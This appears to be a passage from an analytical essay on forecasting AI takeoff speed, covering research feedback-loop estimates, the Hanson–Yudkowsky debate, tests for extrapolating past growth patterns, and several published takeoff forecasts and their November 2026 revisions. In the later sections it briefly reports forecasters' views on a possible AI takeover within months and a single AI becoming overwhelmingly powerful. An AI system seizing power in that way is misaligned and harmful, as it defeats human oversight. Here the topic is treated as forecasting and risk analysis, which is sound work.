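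Cunningham and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require surveys. If a company spends a share S of its research budget on running AI researchers, the elasticity of research effort to capability is γS, where γ compares the value of a better model with the value of running more copies. Estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. For γS to reach the threshold of 0.15, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. With a hypothetical share of 10 per cent, the loop gain would be between 0.1 and 0.2. No company publishes this share, though it may be the most informative single number one could disclose.

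### Why Ramez Naam gets a much weaker loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. That corresponds to a current loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.6 would need to rise by a factor of only 1.7.

The table shows that the productivity gain alone can account for the difference. Counting labour as a third of research effort lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.2, and also halving the gain that staff reported lowers it to 0.1. Both calculations keep the same assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much more productive the whole research process becomes when researchers feel four times as productive.

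Naam's range is easier to defend than 0.6 as an average since early 2025, because the 0.6 estimate applies a generous survey answer about people to compute as well. But it is hard to explain METR's findings with a loop that weak. While outside inputs such as people and compute grow steadily, a loop below the threshold eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − loop gain). A loop gain of 0.2 makes progress only 1.25 times as fast, and a gain of 0.1 only about 1.1 times. If AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress, either the loop has become much stronger than its average or part of the speedup was a one-off gain.

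### How progress can double below the threshold

METR's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, and it does not prove that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Under the same formula, a loop gain of 0.5 is enough to double algorithmic progress for as long as outside inputs keep growing at their usual rate. This calculation leaves out the extra help researchers get when larger training runs improve the models they use, which would raise the pace further.

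METR's figure implies that algorithmic progress a little more than tripled, if compute growth still adds about 10 points a year. The total rose from 15.5 points a year to 29, so the contribution from algorithms rose from about 6 points to about 19. A loop gain of about 0.7 could sustain that increase permanently.

It could not do so at once, though. If the loop gain went from zero to 0.5 overnight and efficiency had been tripling each year, algorithmic progress would be about 1.5 times as fast after one year and 1.8 times as fast after two. Anthropic's scores sped up more quickly than that, so one-off gains probably contributed. Such gains come when a company moves a large amount of compute to AI coders, when its staff learn to use agents well, or when agents make easy optimisations that nobody had had time for. Cunningham and colleagues cite widespread experience of agents soon reaching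 diminishing returns when they improve an algorithm on their own.

What happens next depends on the loop gain and on outside inputs. Each case in the table starts with algorithmic progress at twice its old pace and assumes λ = 1, β = 1 and instant feedback. In the last column, growth in people and compute alone would triple research effort every year.

| Loop gain | Pace after one year, outside inputs fixed | Pace after one year, outside inputs growing |
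|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1 times the old pace | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 1.0 | 2.0 times | 6.0 times |
| 1.1 | 2.6 times | 10 times |

With a loop gain of 0.6, a company that stopped hiring and buying chips would lose almost all of the speedup within a year. If it kept expanding, progress would keep accelerating for a while, then level off at 2.5 times the old pace. Progress at Anthropic could therefore accelerate further next year even if the loop had not crossed the threshold. The largest figures in the last column are too high for a real company because improvements take months to pass through a training run.

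### Observations that would separate the cases

The decisive test is whether progress keeps accelerating after adjusting for growth in staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Companies won't hold these inputs constant just to take a measurement, but they could report them with each model generation's score. If the acceleration disappears after the adjustment, it came from spending. If the adjusted pace jumps once and then falls back, AI gave one-off help. If the adjusted pace climbs over several generations, that would be evidence of a loop gain above 1.

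Companies could learn the answer sooner by randomly giving some research teams the newest model and others an older one. Some people refused to take part in METR's trials, but few would refuse here because everyone would still have a good AI system. A difference of one ECI point between the models would be too small to detect, but five points would be enough for a useful test. With that difference, teams with the newer model would get about 2.2 times as much research effort from the same staff and compute at the threshold, and about 1.5 times as much at 9 per cent per point. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the return per point was rising towards 15 per cent.

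The self-reports already allow a crude version of this calculation. Staff said their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If the models were 10 points apart, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate, productivity rose 7 per cent per point, below the threshold even before any correction for labour's share. If they were only 4 points apart, it rose about 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Even a large productivity gain is therefore hard to interpret until it is divided by the gain in capability.

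The next doubling of AI labour would also test the compute bottleneck. Suppose that labour is now worth 12 times what it was, as Anthropic's staff report, and that it began as a third of research effort. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, going from 12-fold to 24-fold adds 26 per cent to research effort. If it is 0.5, the same doubling adds only 2 per cent, and further increases in labour would add little more. As a simple preliminary check, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

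## Testing whether a past pattern carries over to AI

Estimates of the feedback loop come from farming societies, chip firms, chess engines and the staff of a few AI companies. None comes from AI systems that run their own research, so a forecaster has to judge which estimates would apply to such systems. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how to make that judgement in blog posts in 2008.

### Tested abstractions or underlying causes

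Hanson projected the next jump in growth from a series of earlier ones, which he associated with animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky objected to extending a pattern past a change in what produced it, and called such reasoning "surface". In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015, when human engineers would still be doing the work, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligent engineers.

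He preferred to reason from causes and accept vaguer conclusions. He was confident that faster-thinking engineers would speed up technology, but would not say by how much or whether growth would stay exponential.

Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that any comparison leaves out some details, and its purpose determines which ones matter. Someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the weight of its head but can ignore its texture and colour, which matter for deciding how it would look on a wall. He took his own abstractions from growth economics, where researchers had tried them on many cases over decades. In *Test Near, Apply Far* he added that people invent new theories far too easily, so they should first show that a theory works where evidence is plentiful.

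Yudkowsky's counterexample was the origin of life. Before the first molecule that copied itself, nothing had searched for better designs, so no comparison with an earlier event could have predicted birds. But atoms still behaved as they always had, and someone who understood them could in principle have worked out what a self-copying arrangement would do. He saw an AI that rewrites its own way of thinking as a similarly new arrangement of familiar parts. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he also complained that using the word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly settles the conclusion in advance.

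Hanson conceded that an observer who knew only the history before humans might not have had enough evidence to anticipate them. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't think of a historical case in which the two methods had conflicted, so neither had a track record against the other.

Their forecasts from that year suggest that both methods can go wrong. Hanson projected from trends that people would emulate human brains in software before they succeeded in programming AI directly. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI trained on text now writes much of the code at AI companies. Yudkowsky wrote in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) that building a neural network and expecting it to think was like building a computer in the shape of a person and hoping it would walk. A commenter later noted that this had aged poorly, since the leading AI systems are neural networks. Yudkowsky was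 right that resembling a brain does not make something intelligent, but his causal reasoning left out what training on enormous amounts of data would do.

In the comments on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson described the two approaches as ends of a continuum and said the key issue was how well grounded the abstractions are. A forecaster can check this for each pattern separately.

### The Lucas critique

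In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised an objection like Yudkowsky's to the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Economists had fitted these models to people's behaviour under earlier policies, but people adjust their behaviour when policy changes, so the fitted relationships change too.

The usual example of a past pattern that broke down is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Once firms and workers expected the inflation, they built it into prices and wages, and it no longer lowered unemployment. Standard models from the late 1960s failed to predict what the large deficits and rapid money creation of the 1970s would do to output, jobs and prices.

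The same criticism applies to the exponents in Jones's law of research, because they describe how people organised research when skilled labour was expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two kinds of project bring equal gains. The first takes 1 month of work and 10 units of compute, and the second takes 10 months of work and 1 unit of compute. If a month of work costs as much as 10 units of compute, the first kind costs 20 units and the second costs 101. All laboratories therefore run the first kind, and judging from their records, extra staff seem to achieve nothing without extra compute. If AI then cuts the cost of a month's work to 0.1 units, the costs fall to 10.1 and 2 units. Laboratories switch to the second kind, and the same compute supports ten times as many projects. A forecaster who relied on the old records would have predicted no speedup.

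A change in behaviour can also make a forecast based on a past pattern too optimistic. Benchmark scores are a better guide to research ability before companies start training for the benchmarks than afterwards.

The critique gives a reason to expect a fitted number to change but no estimate of how much, and the change may be small. Many economists responded by building their models on things that a new policy shouldn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. In AI research, the nearest equivalents are probably the time a training run takes on given chips, how well small experiments predict large ones, and the physical limits of hardware. AI could change the first two, but who does the research affects all three less than it affects a historical growth rate.

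### Seven tests and how failure shows

The most important test is whether the cause of the past pattern also applies to AI. A forecaster can list who made the improvements, what limited them and why they did more as progress continued, then mark each item that AI would replace. A pattern fails the test if AI would replace the item that determined the speed of progress. It also fails if nobody can complete the list, because forecasters then can't tell what would have to stay the same for the pattern to carry over.

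The further a forecast goes beyond the observed data, the more a small error in an exponent matters. Suppose the estimate of λ, the response of progress to research effort, is wrong by 0.1. The predicted pace of progress is then wrong by 26 per cent for a tenfold rise in effort and by a factor of four for a millionfold rise. It is a warning sign if a forecast requires a larger or faster change in inputs than any in the data.

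A forecaster can check whether the exponent has been stable by splitting the record and estimating the exponent separately for each part. For world population, it has been far from stable. In Kremer's model, the growth rate rises by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in population, but between the 1970s and the 2010s the actual growth rate fell by about 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent rise.

Inputs should also not depend on outputs. Suppose research in some industry achieved nothing, but companies spent 0.2 per cent more on it whenever their products improved by 1 per cent. Dividing the growth rate of product quality by that of research spending would still give returns to research of 5. This problem shows up when spending follows progress instead of preceding it, or when the two move together so closely that the data can't separate their effects on each other. Random assignment of research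 spending avoids the problem, as does an outside event that changes spending for reasons unrelated to progress.

An arbitrary output scale can create or hide acceleration. For a chess engine that improves steadily, the exponent p in the simple growth law is 1 if output is measured as efficiency and 0 if it is measured in Elo points. If switching between reasonable scales changes the conclusion, the forecaster should prefer the scale that measures what determines how much research happens in the next round.

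It is harder to check how people selected the cases. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term "outside view" for looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing. Picking analogies to support an argument would not qualify under his definition, however statistical it looks. A commenter in *Foom Debate, Again* similarly complains that there are unlimited possible reference classes and everyone has a different one. A forecaster's selection is suspect if they can't state an inclusion rule that someone could have applied before knowing how the cases turned out.

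The last test is to count the independent observations, which can be far fewer than the data points. A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* proposed that outside views depend on "exchangeability", which roughly means that without labels on the cases, the forecaster would have no reason to expect the new one to differ from the rest. The commenter saw little justification for either an outside view or an inside view when events are rare and complicated.

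A short series gives Hanson's projection little support. The record of world output contains two jumps, so the pattern that such jumps are similar in size has been confirmed only once. Under a simple rule from Laplace, the chance of an exception after n confirmations is 1/(n + 2), or one third in this case. Hanson gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

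### How AI researchers differ from human ones

The ability to copy AI systems raises the estimate of how much research effort they could add and how soon. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a rough calculation from the GPT-4 era for the first AI that matches human researchers. It assumes the leading company could run 140,000 copies. They would work round the clock, about four times as many hours a year as a person, and lose less time to distraction and poor communication. Together they would do the work of about a million people, a hundred times the 10,000 or so who might have contributed to building the system.

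Copying may also spread new skills faster. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AI systems with different designs to have great difficulty trading what they had learned. A company that runs copies of one model can avoid this difficulty by training the model once and replacing every copy with the new version.

Faster thinking raises λ because a faster researcher can learn from each idea before trying the next. As with faster chip designers, this advantage lasts only until experiments limit progress.

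Shared blind spots lower λ. Identical copies tend to overlook the same things, so their agreement is less informative than agreement among people with different training. If many copies rate research ideas and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average rating of 100 copies is about as accurate as that of nine independent judges, and the average of a million copies is only about as accurate as that of ten. The size of this effect is uncertain, because giving copies different instructions or using several models would reduce it, and human researchers share some blind spots too.

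Additional AI researchers are estimated to contribute less once compute is taken into account, because each one uses chips that could have run experiments. Suppose AI does all the research labour on 10 per cent of a company's chips and experiments use the rest. With compute weighted at two thirds of research effort and an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling the labour would raise effort by 26 per cent if the new researchers needed no chips. If their chips come from experiments, the gain falls to 16 per cent. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* also cites an estimate that staff account for only 18 per cent of the cost of training a leading model, so replacing them would free little money for anything else.

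Narrow skill at checkable tasks lowers the estimate at first but can raise it sharply later. Historical data count human researchers, who can also choose a problem, notice a strange result and fix broken equipment. In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could reach human-like performance in one research field without the general abilities behind it. Current models have developed less evenly than that view implies, and are much better at optimisation than at complex debugging.

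A benchmark gain therefore adds less to research than a similar gain in a person's ability would. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* estimates that automating half of the tasks in AI research is like doubling the staff, and automating 90 per cent is like multiplying it by ten. By the same rule, going from 90 to 99 per cent gives another tenfold increase, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the first tasks to be automated could miss most of the effect.

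No researchers in the historical record have had this combination of traits. The effects that would speed up takeoff mainly change how much labour there is and how fast it works, while most of those that would slow it change how much that labour adds to progress. A forecaster who adjusts only the amount of labour will therefore overestimate takeoff speed.

### Three patterns put to the tests

| Test | World population | Semiconductor research | Chess engines |
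|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause | No. New minds came from births | Partly. People did the research and sales paid for it | Mostly. People searched for better algorithms |
| Observed range | Growth peaked at about 2% a year | Effort rose 18-fold in 43 years | Effort rose roughly tenfold in 11 years |
| Stable exponent | No. The response of growth to population changed sign | Unknown. The estimate assumes steady growth | Barely tested |
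| Independent inputs | No, except in the comparison of isolated regions | No. Better chips helped to pay for research | Doubtful. Progress may attract more testing |
| Natural scale | Yes | Partly. Usefulness may rise more slowly than transistor counts | Yes for compute saved, no for Elo points |
| Selection | Only one world is available | Lowest drag of the industries measured | A leading engine with unusually good records |
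| Independent cases | One, plus a few isolated regions | One industry | One engine |

The exponent for world population should not be used in an AI forecast. Its cause has no counterpart in AI research, it has already stopped holding once, and a fast takeoff would involve growth rates dozens of times higher than any in the record. The population record is still useful as qualitative evidence. The isolated regions support the claim that more minds produce more ideas, and the fall in birth rates shows that a feedback loop can stop when one link changes, even if the others still work.

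Semiconductor research gives the upper end of a range, not a central value. Its drag (β) of about 0.2 shows that a technology can spend decades far below the threshold at which harder ideas stop acceleration, but most of the other industries that Bloom and colleagues measured were on the other side of that threshold. The returns of about 5 are also a ratio of growth rates in an industry whose success paid for its research. Engineers clearly improved the chips, so the true figure is not zero, but the record can't show how much of the 5 is due to their work. The time needed to build a factory carries over to AI better than the exponent does, since it would constrain AI engineers as well.

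Chess engines are the closest comparison to AI research, and their estimate can be used in a forecast if the forecaster widens its standard error. Stockfish's estimated returns (r) are 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the chance that they exceed 1 at about 13 per cent. That error covers the fit to one engine and does not include how returns differ between kinds of software.

Erdil and colleagues' central estimates of r for five fields run from 0.83 to 3.5, with a typical spread of a factor of 1.7. If AI differs from chess by that much in either direction, the range within one standard deviation becomes about 0.5 to 1.5, and the chance that r exceeds 1 rises to about 37 per cent. Part of the spread is measurement error in the other four fields, so if chess is the right centre, the true chance probably lies between the earlier estimate and 37 per cent. Even then, the chess estimate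 measures returns to testing more changes, not to adding labour alone.

### Whether such numbers lend false precision

Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a fast takeoff. He expected sudden insights, bottlenecks and windfalls, and thought that a process building on its own results would amplify even small irregularities. He therefore made only the qualitative prediction that self-improvement would lead to an explosion. His doubt is a good objection to giving a single date or an exponent to two decimal places, because people repeat such figures without the assumptions behind them.

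Even a qualitative forecast depends on quantities. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving loop should either stall or explode, because a gradual takeoff would need almost exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. The growth law can be used to test this by checking how wide a range of exponents leads to gradual progress. In the earlier examples, with λ at 0.6, a thousandfold improvement took 67 months when r was 0.8 and 30 months when it was 1.2, so a fairly wide range of returns gives a takeoff that lasts years. Yudkowsky could reply that real progress would be too uneven for the model, but the disagreement would then be about how smooth progress is likely to be.

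Hanson also used probabilities to locate his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky. He put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Without the figures, both could have called the event "possible". People who decline to give a number still have to act on some guess about how much time there is, but others can't check that guess unless it is stated.

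Forecasters can avoid false precision by giving a range, naming the assumption that affects it most, and checking whether the decision changes within it. A safety measure that takes six months to prepare can wait until takeoff begins, whether takeoff lasts 30 months or 67, but one that takes four years would then be ready in time only in the slower case.

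## Combining the evidence into a forecast

Published forecasts of takeoff speed use the growth law to project future progress from a few numbers for AI. These forecasts all combine measurements with guesses, and the guesses usually determine the result.

| Forecast | Taken from data | Set by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) | Past growth in spending on compute, hardware performance and algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed to automate all cognitive work, and how much less would automate part of it |
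| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Returns to research in computer vision; recent pace of algorithmic progress | Corrections to those returns, distance to the limits of software, and most of the initial speed-up |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast (2025) | Survey answers from AI researchers | Time people would need for each step, and how much AI speeds it up |

In Davidson's 2023 model, the central estimate was that takeoff would last about three years, measured from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Davidson and Houlden note that this model included partial automation, hardware research and growing investment, which their own model leaves out to treat software in more detail.

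### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The model starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. The three main inputs are the initial speed-up in software progress (2-fold to 32-fold, median 8), the returns to research (0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2), and the distance to the limits of software (6 to 16 powers of ten in efficiency). A fourth, less important input covers diminishing returns to parallel labour.

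The estimate of the returns starts from one measurement, Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden raise it to about 4, for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. They give a reason for each correction, but the corrections raise the estimate about threefold and then lower it by a similar factor.

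The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first such AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. They then list ways to improve on human learning, such as better teaching material and fewer physical constraints than a brain has, and guess a factor for each.

The simulation repeatedly draws random values from these ranges. In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. Because Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of past progress, three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before, could be more than 10 times as fast, and won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

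Some of the model's results follow directly from the ranges chosen for its inputs. About 58 per cent of the range for returns lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so the roughly 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump is an assumption. The simulation is more informative about how inputs combine. For example, allowing for the time needed to retrain AI models hardly changes the results, because some of the efficiency gains can go towards shortening training.

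### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the rapid AI development scenario *AI 2027*, uses a different method. For each step between two levels of AI, it estimates how long people alone would need with fixed compute, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up from AI during the step |
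|---|---|---|
| Best human coder's level to best AI researcher's level | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5-fold to 25-fold |
| Best AI researcher's level to far beyond it | 19 years | 25-fold to 250-fold |
| Far beyond the best AI researcher to far beyond people at everything | 95 years | 250-fold to 2,000-fold |

The medians add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast's speed-ups shorten to about one year. Halving every speed-up would double that to about two years. For the last step, the 80 per cent interval for human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the median of 95 years gives very little information. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable because there was so little evidence to extrapolate from.

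### A worked forecast

The forecast below illustrates the method with rounded inputs and should not be quoted as a prediction. It estimates how much algorithmic progress would happen in the first year after AI takes over all research labour, if compute stayed fixed. Before that point, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so a thousandfold improvement would take 6.3 years.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
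|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Elasticity of research effort to AI labour (b) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Initial speed-up | 2-fold | 8-fold | 25-fold |
| Remaining room for improvement | 10⁴-fold | 10⁸-fold | 10¹³-fold |

The value of r ranges from roughly the chess estimate to the top of Eth and Davidson's range. The elasticity b represents the compute bottleneck, and a low b means extra labour adds little without more experiments. The room for improvement is smaller than Davidson and Houlden assume, because their assumption would require gains far beyond any that researchers have measured. AI labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. The response of discovery to research effort, λ, is 0.6 in every case.

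The middle case goes as follows.

1. Tripling every year means doubling every 7.6 months. With an 8-fold speed-up, the first doubling takes a little under one month.
2. The loop gain is r × b = 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. This is below 1, so progress slows after the initial jump.
3. Each doubling takes 2^(λ/r − λb) times as long as the last. At the start this is 2^(0.5 − 0.3), or about 1.15.
4. A 10⁸-fold improvement is 26.6 doublings. Following Davidson and Houlden, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so later doublings slow down more.
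5. Adding up the time, with the pace changing continuously, gives 6.7 doublings in the first year. That is a hundredfold improvement, or 4.2 years of progress at the old rate.

By the end of that year, progress is only about twice as fast as it was before automation.

| Case | Loop gain at start | Progress in first year, at the old rate | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.16 | 1.2 years | effectively never |
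| Middle | 0.6 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| High | 1.6 | 22 years | under 2 months |

In the low case, progress is slower at the end of the year than it was before automation, because compute has stopped growing and AI labour cannot make up for it. In the high case, efficiency at one point doubles every three days. That is much shorter than a training run, so real generation times would probably keep progress below this upper bound. If software has supplied half of overall AI progress, halving the first-year figures roughly converts them to overall progress.

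The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

| Input changed | First-year progress, low to high value | Time to a thousandfold improvement, low to high value |
|---|---|---|
| r | 3.0 to 6.6 years | 12 years to 11 months |
| b | 3.3 to 5.8 years | 6 years to 14 months |
| Initial speed-up | 1.6 to 6.7 years | 10 years to 10 months |
| Room for improvement | 3.8 to 4.4 years | 7 years to 2 years |
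| b and initial speed-up together | 1.4 to 9.1 years | 25 years to 4 months |

When inputs are varied one at a time, the initial speed-up matters most in the first year, and r matters as much over a thousandfold improvement. But the compute bottleneck affects both b and the initial speed-up, so varying them separately makes little sense. Thirty times as many researchers working 30 times as fast provide 900 times as much labour, and 900^(λb) gives initial speed-ups of about 2, 8 and 26 for the three values of b. When b and the initial speed-up change together, as in the last row, the bottleneck affects the forecast more than anything else.

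The example may also count the bottleneck twice, because it multiplies Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 by b when the 1.2 already allows for fixed compute. Without that multiplication, first-year progress in the middle case rises from 4.2 to 7.9 years. A forecaster who borrows a value of r therefore has to check whether it covers returns to labour alone or to labour and compute together.

### Estimates that share data

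Several forecasts can agree because they use the same evidence. Eth and Davidson base their estimate of returns on Epoch AI's computer vision figure. Davidson and Houlden start from the same figure, so their estimate doesn't confirm the first. They also take some of their estimates of the initial speed-up from the *AI 2027* team, so agreement between those two forecasts is weaker evidence that either is right.

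The same problem appears in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), which used six methods to predict when AI could replace all of a company's human researchers. The median dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods included extrapolating Anthropic's capability scores, its staff's reports of their own productivity and its index of automated work. These calculations differ but rely heavily on data from one company. If Anthropic's recent gains partly reflect catching up with competitors, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

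Averaging n equally reliable estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ reduces the typical error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Six estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones, so averaging them reduces the typical error by 9 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if they were independent. Nobody knows the true correlation, but a forecaster can list the data behind each estimate, average those that share a source, and then combine the groups. If all six estimates use one company's data, a rough figure from a second company may deserve more weight than a seventh calculation from the first company's data.

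### Forecasts made before the measurements

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

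The question was about effective compute, which combines more computation with better algorithms. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This does not settle the question, because the finding concerns capability scores at one company and uses a later baseline. But it makes the superforecasters' estimate of 8 per cent look low, because the pace appears to have risen much of the way towards tripling with more than two years left.

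Even once we know whether the acceleration happened, we will have little evidence about which group forecasts better. The experts gave the acceleration 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the superforecasters gave the opposite outcome only 1.15 times the probability that the experts did.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for 2026, according to thezvi. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had judged that year's progress to be somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

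On most readings, the later measurements exceed Greenblatt's range. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at 1.7-fold by crediting AI with 80 per cent of the increase over the old pace. The earlier calculation gave 1.6, or 1.3 (the top of Greenblatt's range) if AI caused only half of the increase. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low for Anthropic, but the evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own data in November 2026 and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's main one.

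### Who revised in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected smaller speed-ups before that point. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again and somewhat more confidence in them.

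METR's report changed them much more. Eli Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the first milestone had been about 2030, as thezvi reports.

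Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7-fold or more by November at under 4 per cent. The model may have been wrong, but METR's measurement may be wrong too. Suppose METR had a 70 per cent chance of reporting a figure this high if the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 10 per cent chance if it was lower. Someone who had fully trusted the 4 per cent should then raise it to only about 23 per cent. The group's method that gives the earliest date, February 2027, keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's figure, and so treats that figure as correct. The group is reasonably looking for faults in its old model, but its forecast should also allow for error in METR's estimate.

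Paul Christiano had long argued for a gradual takeoff, but in November he said that AI was on course for very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He is on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. If AI did take over that soon and then doubled world output within a year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's 2018 test, because output would not first have doubled over four years.

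Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that the public discussion often merged. He made a strong update towards AI soon automating AI research, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three links:

- Better AI adds more research labour than he had thought, so he considers this link much stronger.
- More labour adds somewhat more to total research effort than he had thought. METR's result counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It does not test the view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
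- More research effort improves AI a little more than he had thought, because some of the recent acceleration seems to come from progress getting easier.

This treatment fits the evidence better than applying METR's headline figure to the whole loop. The second link also matters most in the worked forecast, and Davidson thinks it is the link where METR's report changed least.

### Who did not revise, and why

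thezvi made only minor changes because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace, and he thought others should have believed them sooner. He puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. His position shows that an unchanged forecast need not be a sceptical one.

Ramez Naam remained sceptical because of how AI performs on companies' everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI. At OpenAI, AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after he corrected for unclear or impossible requests. At Google the figure was 9 minutes. Extrapolations from benchmark scores gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark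 trend implied.

Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's task lengths are for a skilled programmer who is new to the problem, and METR had estimated that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four. The slow growth is a better argument, because a constant difference in measurement would not affect the trend.

Naam's data are strong evidence against assuming that AI can already do long research projects alone. They are weaker evidence about the present speed-up, most of which comes from AI assisting people. AI can help a researcher a great deal by doing many short tasks, and Mother Jones notes that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Naam also cites Imas and Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.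 If they are right, much of the acceleration would disappear once those inputs stopped growing so fast.

### Observations that would change forecasters' minds

Some forecasters have said in advance what evidence would change their forecasts, which makes it harder to reinterpret every result as support. The most detailed list is in the post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, which grades possible observations by strength. In a pilot study, METR asked participants how hypothetical test results would change their probability of a threefold acceleration.

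| Observation | Stated effect |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies near their limits | Strong evidence that returns to labour exceed 1 |
| A randomised trial shows that extra research labour brings compounding gains | Strong evidence that returns to labour exceed 1 |
| Researchers with few chips keep making large contributions to algorithms | Strong evidence that experiments need little compute |
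| Methods found in small experiments keep working at large scale | Strong evidence that experiments need little compute |
| Companies keep making up for less compute with better staff | Medium evidence that returns to labour exceed 1 |
| Automated coders bring large productivity gains | Weak evidence, because choosing good research problems may become the constraint |
| AI outperforms people on open-ended research projects lasting a month | Superforecasters' median rises from 8 to 18 per cent; experts' from 20 to 20.5 |
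| AI outperforms people on day-long research tasks | Little change, because many forecasters already expected it by 2027 |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Experts think threefold acceleration more likely than not; some superforecasters remain much more sceptical |

Much of the public evidence from 2026, such as staff surveys and counts of AI-written code, falls under automated coders, which the post grades as weak. Training compute is still growing, so the first observation in the table has not yet occurred.

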